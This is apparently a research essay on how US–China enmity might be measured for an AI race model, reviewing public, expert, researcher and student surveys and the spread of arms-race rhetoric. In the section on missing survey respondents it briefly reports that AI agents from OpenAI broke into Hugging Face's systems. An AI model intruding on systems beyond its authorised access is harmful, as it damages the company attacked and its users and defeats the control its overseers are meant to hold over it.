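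One test is whether a measure gives similar results when researchers repeat it. For the standard gamble, the results are mixed:

- In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people who faced the same choice between gambles twice chose the same option 70.8% of the time. This was a demanding test, since they were close to having no preference.
- For *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, researchers interviewed 21 people in Lebanon again after three to four weeks. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.67, slightly below the usual standard of 0.7, but the average value changed by only 0.009.
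- *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents* reports weaker agreement, with rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.37.

Individual answers can therefore vary a lot while the group average hardly changes. This matters little in a survey of thousands of people, but it makes the enmity of one president or chief executive hard to measure. Researchers also shouldn't wait too long before repeating a measure, because a new export ban or lawsuit could change people's enmity in the meantime.

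A good proxy should also agree with other measures of enmity. *Validity of Willingness to Pay Measures under Preference Uncertainty* runs this kind of test by checking whether people who said they would pay more to avoid solar radiation management (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) also saw it as riskier and less acceptable. Similarly, people who accept a high risk in Question 1 should be more willing to support policies that hurt the rival, even if those policies leave them somewhat worse off. If the proxy agrees just as closely with measures of distrust, or of how much money is at stake, it probably isn't measuring enmity in particular.

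The hardest test of a proxy for enmity is whether it predicts later conduct. If the proxy works, then of two companies with the same lead and the same profits at stake, the one whose rival scores higher on enmity should cut its testing more. The conduct also has to differ from the data used to build the proxy, since past lawsuits might predict future ones only because legal disputes drag on. Because there are only two superpowers and a few leading companies, researchers would have to compare many decisions by the same competitors, and a single change of leader could change the pattern.

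## What do the American and Chinese publics think of each other and of AI cooperation?

Surveys of the general public rarely ask people to weigh a rival's success against a disaster. They usually ask how people feel about the other country, whether it is a threat, or how much they want their own country to lead. The answers can't give a value for e, but they show that people who are hostile to a rival are often still willing to cooperate with it.

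### An early experiment on the arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed Americans in 2018 and published the results in 2019. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, they describe an experiment in which everyone read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read a short news article with one of three messages:

- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. A senior official from the National Security Council made this case.
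- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The article quoted Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and people should use AI for the good of everyone. The article quoted Stephen Hawking.

Everyone then rated two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if the United States lost some of its advantages.

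On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment in AI and cooperation. The correlation between the two ratings was only −0.05, so whether someone wanted more military AI barely predicted whether they wanted to cooperate. If hostility and cooperation were opposite ends of one scale, the correlation would be strongly negative, and a message that reduced support for one policy would increase support for the other. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but no message clearly changed support for cooperation.

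The result also fits the race model, where a warning about catastrophe lowers e even if people feel exactly the same about China.

Both findings call for caution. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which would hide part of a negative correlation. Others may not have noticed that the policies conflict, since those who read Musk's warning were more likely to treat them as alternatives. With three messages and two policies, there were six chances to find an effect. Hawking's article contained the same warning about war but had no clear effect.

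Zhang and Dafoe also asked how likely the two countries were to be able to cooperate on various problems. The average answer ranged from 40% for preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy to 48% for making sure that AI shares human values. This question comes closer to measuring trust than enmity, but it doesn't quite measure trust in China, because respondents who thought cooperation unlikely might have expected the United States to refuse.

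### How Americans see China and its AI

Americans have become slightly friendlier towards China. Silver and Clancy (2026), in *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*, report two surveys by Pew Research Center, one of 8,512 adults in January and one of 3,507 in March. In January, 60% called China a competitor of the United States, 28% an enemy and 10% a partner. The table compares the "enemy" answers with favourable opinions of China:

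| Spring | Favourable opinion of China | China is an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 21% | 34% |
| 2022 | 16% | 25% |
| 2023 | 14% | 38% |
| 2024 | 16% | 42% |
| 2025 | 21% | 33% |
| 2026 | 27% | 28% (January) |

Between 2021 and 2022, the share of Americans who liked China fell, but so did the share who called it an enemy. Most of the drop in the enemy share happened within a few months. It was still 35% in January 2022, according to detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026). Russia invaded Ukraine that February, which may have given Americans a clearer example of an enemy. Disliking a country and regarding it as an enemy are different attitudes, and a researcher could find opposite trends depending on which one they asked about.

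Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). It found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it not too important or not at all important. Those who thought it extremely or very important included 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, and 56% of people aged 65 and over and 26% of those under 30. Republicans and older people are also more likely to call China an enemy. This pattern would fit hostility making people want the United States to lead in AI, but these groups may care more about their country leading in general.

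RAND surveyed 2,000 Americans in spring 2025. On a scale from 0 to 10, 37% gave the highest rating to the importance of US leadership in AI, and 38% gave the highest rating to their concern if China became the leader. People who knew more about AI thought US leadership mattered more, but they were no more or less concerned about Chinese leadership. RAND concludes that this concern comes from broader rivalry with China rather than fear of AI. The inference is weak, because people who know little about AI may still fear what China could do with it. Asking some respondents about China and others about another country, such as Japan, would be more informative. Any extra concern about China would then be due to something about China, not just the wish for the US to be first.

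RAND's question about Chinese leadership is the closest of these to eliciting e, because it is about how bad a rival's success would be. But respondents don't compare that outcome with a disaster, so someone who answered 10 might accept only a 5% risk of disaster to stop China from leading, or as much as 60%.

### How much does the wording matter?

American Compass, a think tank that wants the United States to stop selling advanced AI chips to China, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,000 registered voters in May 2026. In the American Compass AI and China Survey (2026), 50% said that winning the AI race with China was very important (32%) or somewhat important (18%), compared with 77% who told Pew that US leadership was at least somewhat important. The samples and questions were different, but the gap is probably partly because American Compass also offered the answer "AI is not a 'race,'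 everyone benefits from technological progress", which a quarter of voters chose. That answer sounds like low enmity, though someone could agree that everyone benefits from progress without being happy for China to build the most powerful system.

American Compass also calculates a "net hostility" of 42 points by subtracting the share of voters who call China an ally or potential partner from the share who call it a rival or an adversary. But a rival can be just a competitor, so this figure includes people who feel no hostility. When Pew offered the milder word "competitor", most respondents chose it, and fewer than three in ten chose "enemy".

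The question about chip exports was also worded in favour of a ban on sales to China. It gave voters an argument for each side, but only the argument for a ban included a rebuttal, which was that China would never let an American company control its market. After a follow-up question about selling older chips, 58% preferred to ban all sales. Support might have been lower with a more balanced question.

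American Compass then asked people who wanted restrictions which argument they found most convincing. Of those who wanted a complete ban, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime such as the Chinese Communist Party. Fewer than a fifth chose the argument that the United States is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead. So a wish to win explains only a small part of this support for a ban, and distrust of what China's rulers would do with AI seems to explain more, although some people may have chosen the first argument because they dislike the regime.

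Most hawkish voters in an American Compass survey still wanted to cooperate with China on trade. American Compass classed 39% of its sample as China hawks because they saw China as a rival or adversary, opposed Chinese investment and wanted restrictions on chip sales. Asked about the coming summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, 55% of these hawks wanted a deal that would increase economic cooperation, and 24% wanted a harder line. Support for a deal was higher, at 81%, among voters who took the friendlier position on all three issues. People had to choose between the deal and the harder line, so this finding doesn't share the weakness of agree-or-disagree questions. But the question was about trade, and a hawk might want to sell China soybeans without wanting to work with it on AI.

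### How Chinese people see the United States

*Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports a Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Carter Center telephone survey of 1,002 adults in mainland China between April and June 2025. In the survey, 17% called the United States a friend to China, and 83% said it wasn't one. The full questionnaire, NORC's *2025 Chicago Council Survey* (2025), offered only "friend" and "not a friend", though people could say they didn't know. Majorities also said that India and South Korea weren't friends. If the survey had offered Pew's three choices, many of the 83% might have called the United States a competitor.

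Asked how China should deal with the United States, 23% of respondents preferred friendly cooperation, 15% preferred actively limiting US power, and 61% wanted to do each when appropriate. The questionnaire listed eight possible threats to China, including cyberattacks and economic competition with the United States, but AI was not among them.

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) did ask about AI. In July and September 2025, it surveyed 2,000 people online for Tsinghua CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025). They rated 17 threats to China from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high):

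| Threat | Average score | Rated high or very high |
|---|---|---|
| US–China strategic competition | 3.60 | 60% |
| Technological blockade and decoupling | 3.28 | 44% |
| Use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 34% |
| Uncontrolled general AI or superintelligence | 2.86 | 30% |

Competition with the United States ranked first, and uncontrolled AI ranked thirteenth. These respondents were more worried about other countries denying technology to China than about AI escaping human control. We can't infer a high e from this ranking, because people may score a threat low if they think it is unlikely, while e depends on how bad they think the disaster would be if it happened.

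In the survey, 79% of respondents thought the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise, while 13% thought it wanted healthy competition. These beliefs are about US intentions, so they measure distrust. Average favourability towards the United States was 2.38 out of 5, up from 1.85 the year before. Tsinghua CISS's 2024 survey found that people's negative attitudes were directed at the US government, not at ordinary Americans. That distinction matters more if a government would win an AI race than if a company would.

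A small experiment in the 2025 survey shows how easily such ratings change. People who read no news reports gave the United States 41 points out of 100. Those who first read negative reports gave it 35, those who read positive reports gave it 48, and those who read neutral reports gave it 50. The choice of news reports could therefore change the average by as much as 15 points. This makes a general favourability score a poor measure of any stable preference people have about who should build advanced AI.

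A later survey by the Carter Center and Emory University found more hostility. In *Threat and Opportunity*, 73% of 2,506 Chinese adults surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026 called the United States a threat to China's national security, up from 61% in a preliminary survey in summer 2025. But 68% said the two countries had a common interest in technological innovation. If both figures cover the whole sample, at least 41% held both views (73 + 68 − 100). As in the American surveys, people could see a threat and still see a common interest.

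*China from the Ground Up*, by Liu, Guang and colleagues, describes 16 online surveys that the University of California San Diego ran between 2019 and early 2024. Each had about 1,000 urban respondents, and their average feelings towards the United States were never better than neutral. From 2010 to 2016, Pew Research Center had found that between 40% and 58% of Chinese people had a favourable view of the United States. The later surveys cover only urban internet users, as China Data Lab's *China from the Ground Up* page acknowledges, so part of the difference may be due to who answered.

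### Do Chinese respondents say what they think?

China Data Lab also warns that people may give the answers the regime prefers. Researchers test for this with a list experiment, which works as follows:

1. They divide respondents into two groups at random.
2. One group sees a list of, say, three harmless statements. The other sees the same list with a sensitive statement added, such as "I support the Communist Party."
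3. Everyone reports only how many of the statements they agree with, not which ones.
4. If the averages are 1.4 and 2.0, about 60% of the second group must agree with the sensitive statement.

List experiments ask people how many statements on a list they agree with, not which ones. Since the number usually doesn't reveal someone's view of the sensitive statement, people have less reason to lie. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys*, support for the party was above 90% when researchers asked directly, and between 50% and 70% in list experiments. An earlier online study, *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, found gaps of 16 to 22 percentage points between the two methods. But Hickel's *Support for government in China* cites a list experiment from 2013 with a gap of only 4 points. So the amount of self-censorship is in dispute, and may depend on the year and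 the question.

These experiments were about support for the Chinese government, so they can't be used to correct the 17% share who called the United States a friend. Even the direction of the error is unclear. If people repeat the official line, they will exaggerate their hostility when relations are bad and their friendliness when relations improve. An article in China Leadership Monitor says some respondents try to guess the standard answer, like students in an exam.

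Yawei Liu, a co-author of the Chicago Council and Carter Center survey, was suspicious of some of its other results. In The Star's *What do ordinary Chinese think of US rivalry and Russian, North Korean allies?* (2025), he says that naming Russia and North Korea as China's closest friends contradicts common sense in China.

On 12 May 2025, while interviews for that survey were still under way, China and the United States announced a trade agreement. The share of respondents who called the United States a friend rose from 13% before the announcement to 20% after it, and support for friendly cooperation rose from 18% to 28%. Kafura and colleagues conclude that Chinese attitudes respond to events. That may be right, but the exam comparison suggests that the agreement could also have changed which answer people thought was safe. If half the interviews took place after the announcement, sampling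 error alone could produce a gap of about 6 points, almost as large as the 7-point rise in respondents calling the United States a friend. The 10-point rise in support for cooperation is firmer evidence that answers changed.

Researchers could also use a list experiment to estimate how much of the expressed hostility is sincere. They would add "I think of the United States as an enemy" to a list of statements and compare the result with answers to a direct question.

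### Has anyone asked both publics the same question?

The Chicago Council did so in 2025, though not about AI. Smeltz and Dong, in *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*, compare the telephone survey in China with an online survey of 2,148 Americans that July. Asked how to deal with the other country, the two publics gave almost the same answers:

| Preferred approach | Americans | Chinese |
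|---|---|---|
| Friendly cooperation | 18% | 23% |
| Actively limiting the other's power or influence | 18% | 15% |
| Each when appropriate | 60% | 61% |

The middle option is so reasonable that it probably attracts people with very different views. It could appeal both to someone who would cooperate on everything except weapons and to someone who would cooperate only on trade in toys.

The two publics differed more about leadership. In China, 41% wanted their country to be the dominant world leader, compared with 22% of Americans when the Council last asked them, in 2023. Wanting dominance is closer to enmity than dislike is, because only one country can be dominant. But these figures don't measure how much risk people would take to achieve dominance.

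Surveys that ask both publics about AI are harder to find. The University of California San Diego ran parallel surveys in the two countries in 2020 and 2021, but they covered subjects such as globalisation, nationalism and relations between the two governments. Its 2023 survey was about AI in public services and covered only China. Zhang and Dafoe wrote in their report that they planned to survey Chinese respondents about cooperation on AI. Even Pew's 2026 survey, described in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026), covered 36 countries but not China. There is therefore no good basis for saying which public would be more bothered by the other country's success in AI.

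### Does public opinion constrain leaders?

In the United States, a national majority may have limited influence on policy towards China. In a 2025 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 54% of Americans opposed higher tariffs on Chinese imports, yet Trump repeatedly threatened to raise them that year. But 67% of Republicans supported higher tariffs, so a Republican president could go against the majority and still please his own voters. If the same is true of AI, the views of the president's party would predict policy better than those of the public as a whole.

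AI policy may also give leaders more freedom than tariffs do. People notice higher prices, but they can't easily tell whether a developer has shortened its safety tests or a government has refused to share information about a dangerous model.

Chinese leaders pay attention to public opinion even though they don't face competitive national elections. American Affairs recounts that in 1987 Prime Minister Zhao Ziyang ordered regular surveys of city residents because he worried about public discontent and political instability. In the 2025 Tsinghua CISS survey, 85% supported trade countermeasures when the United States raised tariffs, and most of them gave national dignity as a reason. A government that had encouraged such feelings might find concessions awkward. Yet support for friendly cooperation rose after the trade agreement in May 2025, so leaders who want to compromise may be able to win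 public support for it.

The people closest to power may also be more hostile than the average citizen. According to Stanford SCCEI's *How Do the Chinese People View the “West”?*, a summary of a 2021 study, Communist Party members were 11% more likely than other people to hold negative views of the United States. Most party members have no say over AI policy either, but the difference is a reason not to use average public opinion to estimate the leadership's enmity.

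## What do AI researchers and national-security experts think of rival nations?

Like Chinese Communist Party members, American policymakers seem warier of the rival country than the public is. Lin and Ralston's *The Elusive Consensus* (2026) reports a December 2022 survey about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and pipelines abroad. The respondents were 1,270 US foreign-policy experts and 1,931 members of the public.

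### Who finds China threatening?

The experts were 255 policymakers, 231 think-tank researchers and 789 academics, which adds up to slightly more than the stated total. The policymakers had worked on national security, trade or development in the George W. Bush, Obama or first Trump administration. Everyone rated how much the Initiative threatened the US national interest on a scale from 0 to 6.

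Policymakers' average rating was between 0.82 and 1.07 points higher than that of each other group. Think-tank researchers, academics and the public were all close to neutral. There were also differences within the groups:

- Republicans felt more threatened than Democrats, by 0.28 points among the public and 1.05 points among policymakers.
- Security experts felt more threatened than other experts, by about 0.5 points in think tanks.
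- East Asia experts felt less threatened than other experts, by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

Party affiliation explains only part of the policymakers' higher ratings. Suppose half of the policymakers but only a tenth of the academics were Republicans. Even with a party gap of 1.05 points, this imbalance would account for about 0.4 points of the difference between the two groups.

Lin and Ralston suggest that professional training matters, because security experts tend to think in terms of great-power war. But people who already feared China may have been more likely to become security experts. Lin and Ralston accept that the policymakers may be right. Policymakers may know things that the others don't, in which case their higher ratings could be better informed rather than more hostile.

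### Can China reassure American experts?

The survey also included an experiment. Everyone read that Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, had suggested that concerns about the Initiative's activities in Africa were overstated. Some people read nothing more, while the rest read one of three reasons:

- **Costly signal:** China was cancelling or restructuring African countries' debts, so it wasn't trying to trap them.
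- **Mutual gain:** The Initiative created growth that would benefit Africa, and the United States too if it took part.
- **Fairness:** China was only doing what the United States did in Africa, so criticism of it was hypocritical.

The costly signal lowered think-tank researchers' ratings by 0.50 points. The promise of mutual gain lowered ratings by about 0.53 points among Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts. The appeal to fairness backfired, raising ratings by about 0.23 points among policymakers and the public. Lin and Ralston think this may be because Americans don't yet see China as an equal, so they hear a request for equal treatment as a challenge. None of the reasons seemed to reassure policymakers.

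These effects are less certain than the differences between groups because the experiment divided each group into four, leaving about 58 think-tank researchers and 64 policymakers per version. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error for comparing two versions would be just over half a point in both groups. The effect on think-tank researchers would then be borderline, and the backlash among policymakers could easily be due to chance. A message could also have reassured policymakers by half a point without the experiment detecting it. The backlash among the public is more certain, since about 480 people read each version and the margin of error would be only 0.2 points.

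The messages address different attitudes. Debt relief is evidence of China's intentions, so it should reassure someone who distrusts China. The promise of mutual gain addresses the belief that China's success has to be America's loss, which is closer to enmity. A larger experiment could therefore help to show whether a high threat rating reflects distrust or enmity, though not perfectly, because someone who distrusts China may not believe its promises of mutual gain either.

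### Would the results be the same for AI?

The differences between groups probably apply to AI better than the effects of the messages do. Lin and Ralston chose the Initiative because it involves both trade and security. AI has civilian and military uses, as does a port, which can serve cargo ships or warships. People whose work makes them alert to the military uses of a port are likely to be alert to those of AI.

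The messages would face more obstacles if they were about AI. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a Chinese company has tested its AI properly, whereas an African government can tell whether China has cancelled its debt. Mutual gain would also be harder to believe in. The United States can benefit from a railway that China builds in Kenya, but many American officials might expect to lose power permanently if China built superintelligence first. The survey also took place only weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when AI was a much smaller part of the rivalry than it is now.

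Even the group differences don't give a value for e, because nobody was asked what risk they would take to stop the Initiative. Researchers could repeat the experiment, replacing the Initiative with a Chinese AI project and the debt relief with an offer to admit foreign inspectors. They could also ask respondents what risk of disaster they would accept to prevent the project from succeeding first.

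### How much risk would national-security practitioners accept?

The Institute for Security and Technology's survey of 111 national-security practitioners comes closer to this. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collected answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and 87% of respondents were current or former US government employees. The survey's sponsor and partner was the Future of Life Institute, an organisation behind a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

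Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and 26% put it at 10% or higher. They also gave a limit on how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the sake of the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI:

| Highest acceptable risk | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 35% |
| 1% to under 5% | about 15% |
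| 5% or higher | 26% |
| Too uncertain to say | 24% |

Only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions. Of these, 45% put the actual risk in a higher range than the acceptable risk, 16% put both in the same range, and 39% put the actual risk lower. The report combines the first two groups to find that 61% thought the risk was at or above their own limit. That is 34 people, or 31% of the full sample. According to a heading in the report's appendix, most experts think the risk is above their limit, but only 45% of the 56 did.

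The question about acceptable risk resembles a standard gamble. If giving up leadership meant that a rival would succeed instead, the risk a respondent called acceptable would equal their apparent enmity, and half of the respondents would have an apparent enmity below 0.05. In the example from Roussel and colleagues, two evenly matched states with an enmity below about 0.10 both pause, whatever the other does.

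These answers don't establish that half of these practitioners would want the United States to pause alone. The question mentioned leadership, but respondents had to guess who would lead instead and how safe that country's AI would be. They also had to say what society *should* accept, and people may set a stricter limit when judging what is right than when choosing between two bad options.

Their other answers suggest that many weren't thinking of a pause. When asked to choose between speed and safety in AI development, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Only 12% wanted to prioritise safety strongly, although 31% had said the risk was at or above what they would accept. One explanation is that some expected China to carry on if the United States slowed down, so that American caution would do little to reduce the risk. In that case, distrust would be keeping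 them in a race they considered too dangerous.

The report doesn't describe any question that could test this explanation by asking how the acceptable risk changes with a rival's progress. Researchers could ask for the acceptable risk twice, first supposing that China was three years behind and then three months behind. Someone who expected China to succeed safely, and didn't mind if it did, would have no reason to change their answer. A higher second answer could reflect enmity or distrust. To separate them, researchers could add a version in which inspectors had proved the Chinese system safe.

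### Do these experts want to cooperate with China?

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 54% of the practitioners thought AI would increase the risk of escalation with China, and 7% thought it would reduce it. Among the 42 who answered the section on nuclear weapons, the most feared outcome was an accident, such as a false warning from an AI system during a crisis. That could happen even between countries that trusted each other's intentions, so the escalation figure doesn't show that the practitioners expected China to attack.

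Other answers do suggest distrust or a wish to win. When respondents chose the three greatest AI threats to US national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as to make biological weapons. Fearing what an adversary would do with AI is a form of distrust. Another of the group's main worries about military AI was that adversaries' systems would erode American technological superiority, but someone could worry about that without thinking China malicious or reckless.

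Despite these concerns, 61% of respondents wanted the United States to pursue arms control for weapons that use AI, and only 10% were opposed. But they were less confident that agreements would work. When they rated ways of preventing an AI catastrophe, international coordination came last, with 44% considering it effective, compared with more than 70% for testing AI models. Distrust of China could explain this, but so could doubts about whether anyone can verify an agreement about software. Some respondents said such agreements would be hard to design and enforce, but didn't say that China would want to cheat.

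The sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, has its own view on cooperation. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that the institute's Hamza Chaudhry used the launch event to call for detailed talks with China. That doesn't make the results wrong, but it would be useful to know whether a more hawkish sponsor would get the same results.

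The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, opened a survey on 30 April 2026. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses from foreign-policy experts about what they expected by 2035. More than 80% expected countries to have fragmented rules for AI. Respondents most often said that a deal between the United States and China could lead to a binding international agreement.

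That answer only compares possible routes to an agreement, so it doesn't necessarily show confidence in cooperation. Someone could think that a deal between the two powers was the most likely route and still give it a 2% chance. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal call such a deal a dim prospect, given the state of relations between the two countries.

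More than 70% of the experts thought a serious AI accident would make international rules more coherent. An accident could do this by making disaster look worse, which would lower e. It could also increase trust by making each side believe the other was now frightened enough to keep an agreement.

### Whom do AI researchers trust?

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that asked AI researchers directly about trust. The 524 respondents had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They answered in September and October 2019, only about six months after OpenAI stopped being a pure non-profit, so the results are best treated as historical.

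The researchers imagined that various organisations could strongly shape advanced AI, then rated how much they trusted each one to do so in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). This question is closer to the race model than asking whether China is a threat, because it concerns what an organisation would do if it succeeded. But a low rating could mean that a respondent thought the organisation malicious, careless or incompetent.

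Researchers' trust in non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2, compared with 1.98 for the European Union and 1.74 for the United Nations. Among American companies, researchers had relatively high trust in OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and the least in Facebook. They trusted Chinese companies less than every American company listed except Facebook.

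Researchers working in the United States rated the US military only 0.73, while the American public rated it 1.56 in a similar survey. So a low rating of the Chinese military would not by itself be evidence of hostility to China. To isolate attitudes towards China, we would have to compare each Chinese organisation's rating with that of its American equivalent.

Zhang and colleagues made that comparison for companies, grouping researchers by the country of their first degree. Those who had studied in the United States trusted Western companies much more than Chinese ones. The gap was smaller among those who had studied in China, who trusted both kinds of company more than the American-educated researchers did.

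But a degree from China is a poor proxy for working there. Very few of the respondents did their research in China, so most of those with Chinese degrees had presumably moved abroad. People who choose to work in the West may trust Western companies more than their colleagues who stayed in China do.

AI researchers also seemed less worried about the rivalry than the public was. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated the importance of managing the risks of US–China competition over AI at 1.77, the lowest of 13 issues, while the American public rated it at 2.52. Researchers with Chinese degrees gave it 2.26 and those with American degrees 1.90, but these averages come from only 17 and 39 people, and the difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues warn that some researchers may have thought that the risks were real but that companies and governments couldn't do much about them.

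Co-authorship provides a check on what researchers say about rival nations. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of co-authors for American researchers, and has stayed ahead since. This is evidence that many individual researchers are willing to work together, but the totals are high partly because both countries have many researchers. If researchers chose their co-authors at random, the two countries with the most researchers would still produce the most joint papers. A better test would compare the number of joint papers with the number expected from the size of each country's research community.

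### What do students at China's top universities think?

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, report the views of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. These are the most prestigious universities in China, and many of their graduates go on to influential careers. Of the students, 61% disagreed with the statement "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", 26% agreed, and 14% were neutral or unsure.

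Most of the students therefore thought cooperation was necessary, though they may not have expected it to happen. The result doesn't measure trust, because a student who trusted the United States completely and one who thought it would break every promise could both disagree with the statement. It doesn't measure enmity either, since students may want cooperation only because they think American companies would be reckless without it.

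Two biases may have affected the answers. The students gave their WeChat account names to receive a small payment, and Corvino and Li acknowledge that some may have given answers that the government would like. As the government officially favours cooperation, this would raise the 61%. But the tendency to agree with any statement would lower it, because students who wanted cooperation had to *disagree*. Both biases would raise the 85% who agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, so the wording may explain some of the difference between the two results.

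Most of the students (64%) weren't worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 17% were. They also ranked AI that acts against human intentions as the least likely of several causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Even people who feel no hostility have less reason to slow down in a race if they think a disaster is unlikely.

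### Who is missing from these surveys?

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Respondents in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Ralston | 1,270 US experts | Not given | None sought |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 practitioners | 32% | None |
| Brandt and Segal | 362 foreign-policy experts | Not given | Very few, if any |
| Zhang and colleagues | 524 AI researchers | 17% | Very few |
| Corvino and Li | 1,028 students | Unknown | All |

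A low response rate is a problem mainly if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found respondents through their professional networks and asked those respondents to suggest others. They acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. Such people may also accept less risk, which would make the survey understate enmity among officials in general.

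Zhang and colleagues knew whom they had invited, so they could check for bias. The researchers who answered were less influential, judging by their citations, and more likely to work at universities than those who didn't. The survey may therefore be less informative about researchers at companies, who build the most capable models and have more say over how carefully to test them.

CFR's respondents were mostly the think tank's own members, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older. A younger sample would have predicted fewer competitors in the AI race. Of the experts aged 35 to 49, 61% expected only a few countries or companies to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over.

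Senior officials are especially hard to survey. In Mauro's account of the launch event, Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, a co-author of the survey of practitioners, said her organisation had found them very difficult to reach in the past. Even a good sample goes out of date quickly. The practitioners' survey closed just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lin and Ralston's policymakers had served in administrations that had ended before they answered.

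The biggest gap in the evidence is on the Chinese side. The students at Tsinghua and Peking may have influence one day, but few have it now. Corvino and Li also cite a survey by the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing research organisation, which included Chinese scholars in AI-related fields, but the results they cite from those scholars are about whether and when human-level AI will arrive, not about the United States.

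If the United States is ahead and both sides know it, the enmity that matters most is that of the Chinese officials and company heads who would decide whether to cut corners to catch up. None of these surveys reached them, and American answers can't substitute for theirs.

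## How did the talk of an AI arms race spread, and does it show hostility?

Senior officials and company heads rarely answer surveys, but they give speeches, testify and publish plans. Many American officials and company heads use arms race framing, which presents AI development as a contest between nations that one side must win. People have many reasons to talk about a race, and most don't require hostility, so researchers can't estimate enmity just by finding this language in transcripts.

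### Who promoted the idea in the United States?

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017, when China's State Council, or cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and CSIS, a think tank, responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

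Technology companies soon began using the argument. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

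In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, a government advisory body chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was underprepared and that China's progress should concern all Americans. It called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, also pushed for more spending and won large contracts in the same period.

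Senior officials in Joe Biden's administration, which restricted China's access to advanced chips, increasingly saw AGI as the finish line of the race. They thought whoever built it first might gain lasting dominance. In 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner both published essays arguing that democracies had to stay ahead. Aschenbrenner then launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

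The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale AI's Alexandr Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win the "AI War". Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. But the definition of winning had changed. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said winning meant the world ran on American technology, and he preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips, whereas Amodei wanted to win by keeping those chips out of China.

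The language was still common in 2026. In June, the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) played recent clips of two members of Trump's cabinet. Doug Burgum said the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", and Scott Bessent said the country should keep its lead.

### Do Chinese leaders talk about a race?

China's 2017 plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition. *AGI*, a set of slides by Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), quotes the plan's aim of building "China's first-mover advantage". In October 2018, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI would help China win the initiative in global technological competition. Competing with other countries has therefore been an open goal of Chinese AI policy since at least 2017.

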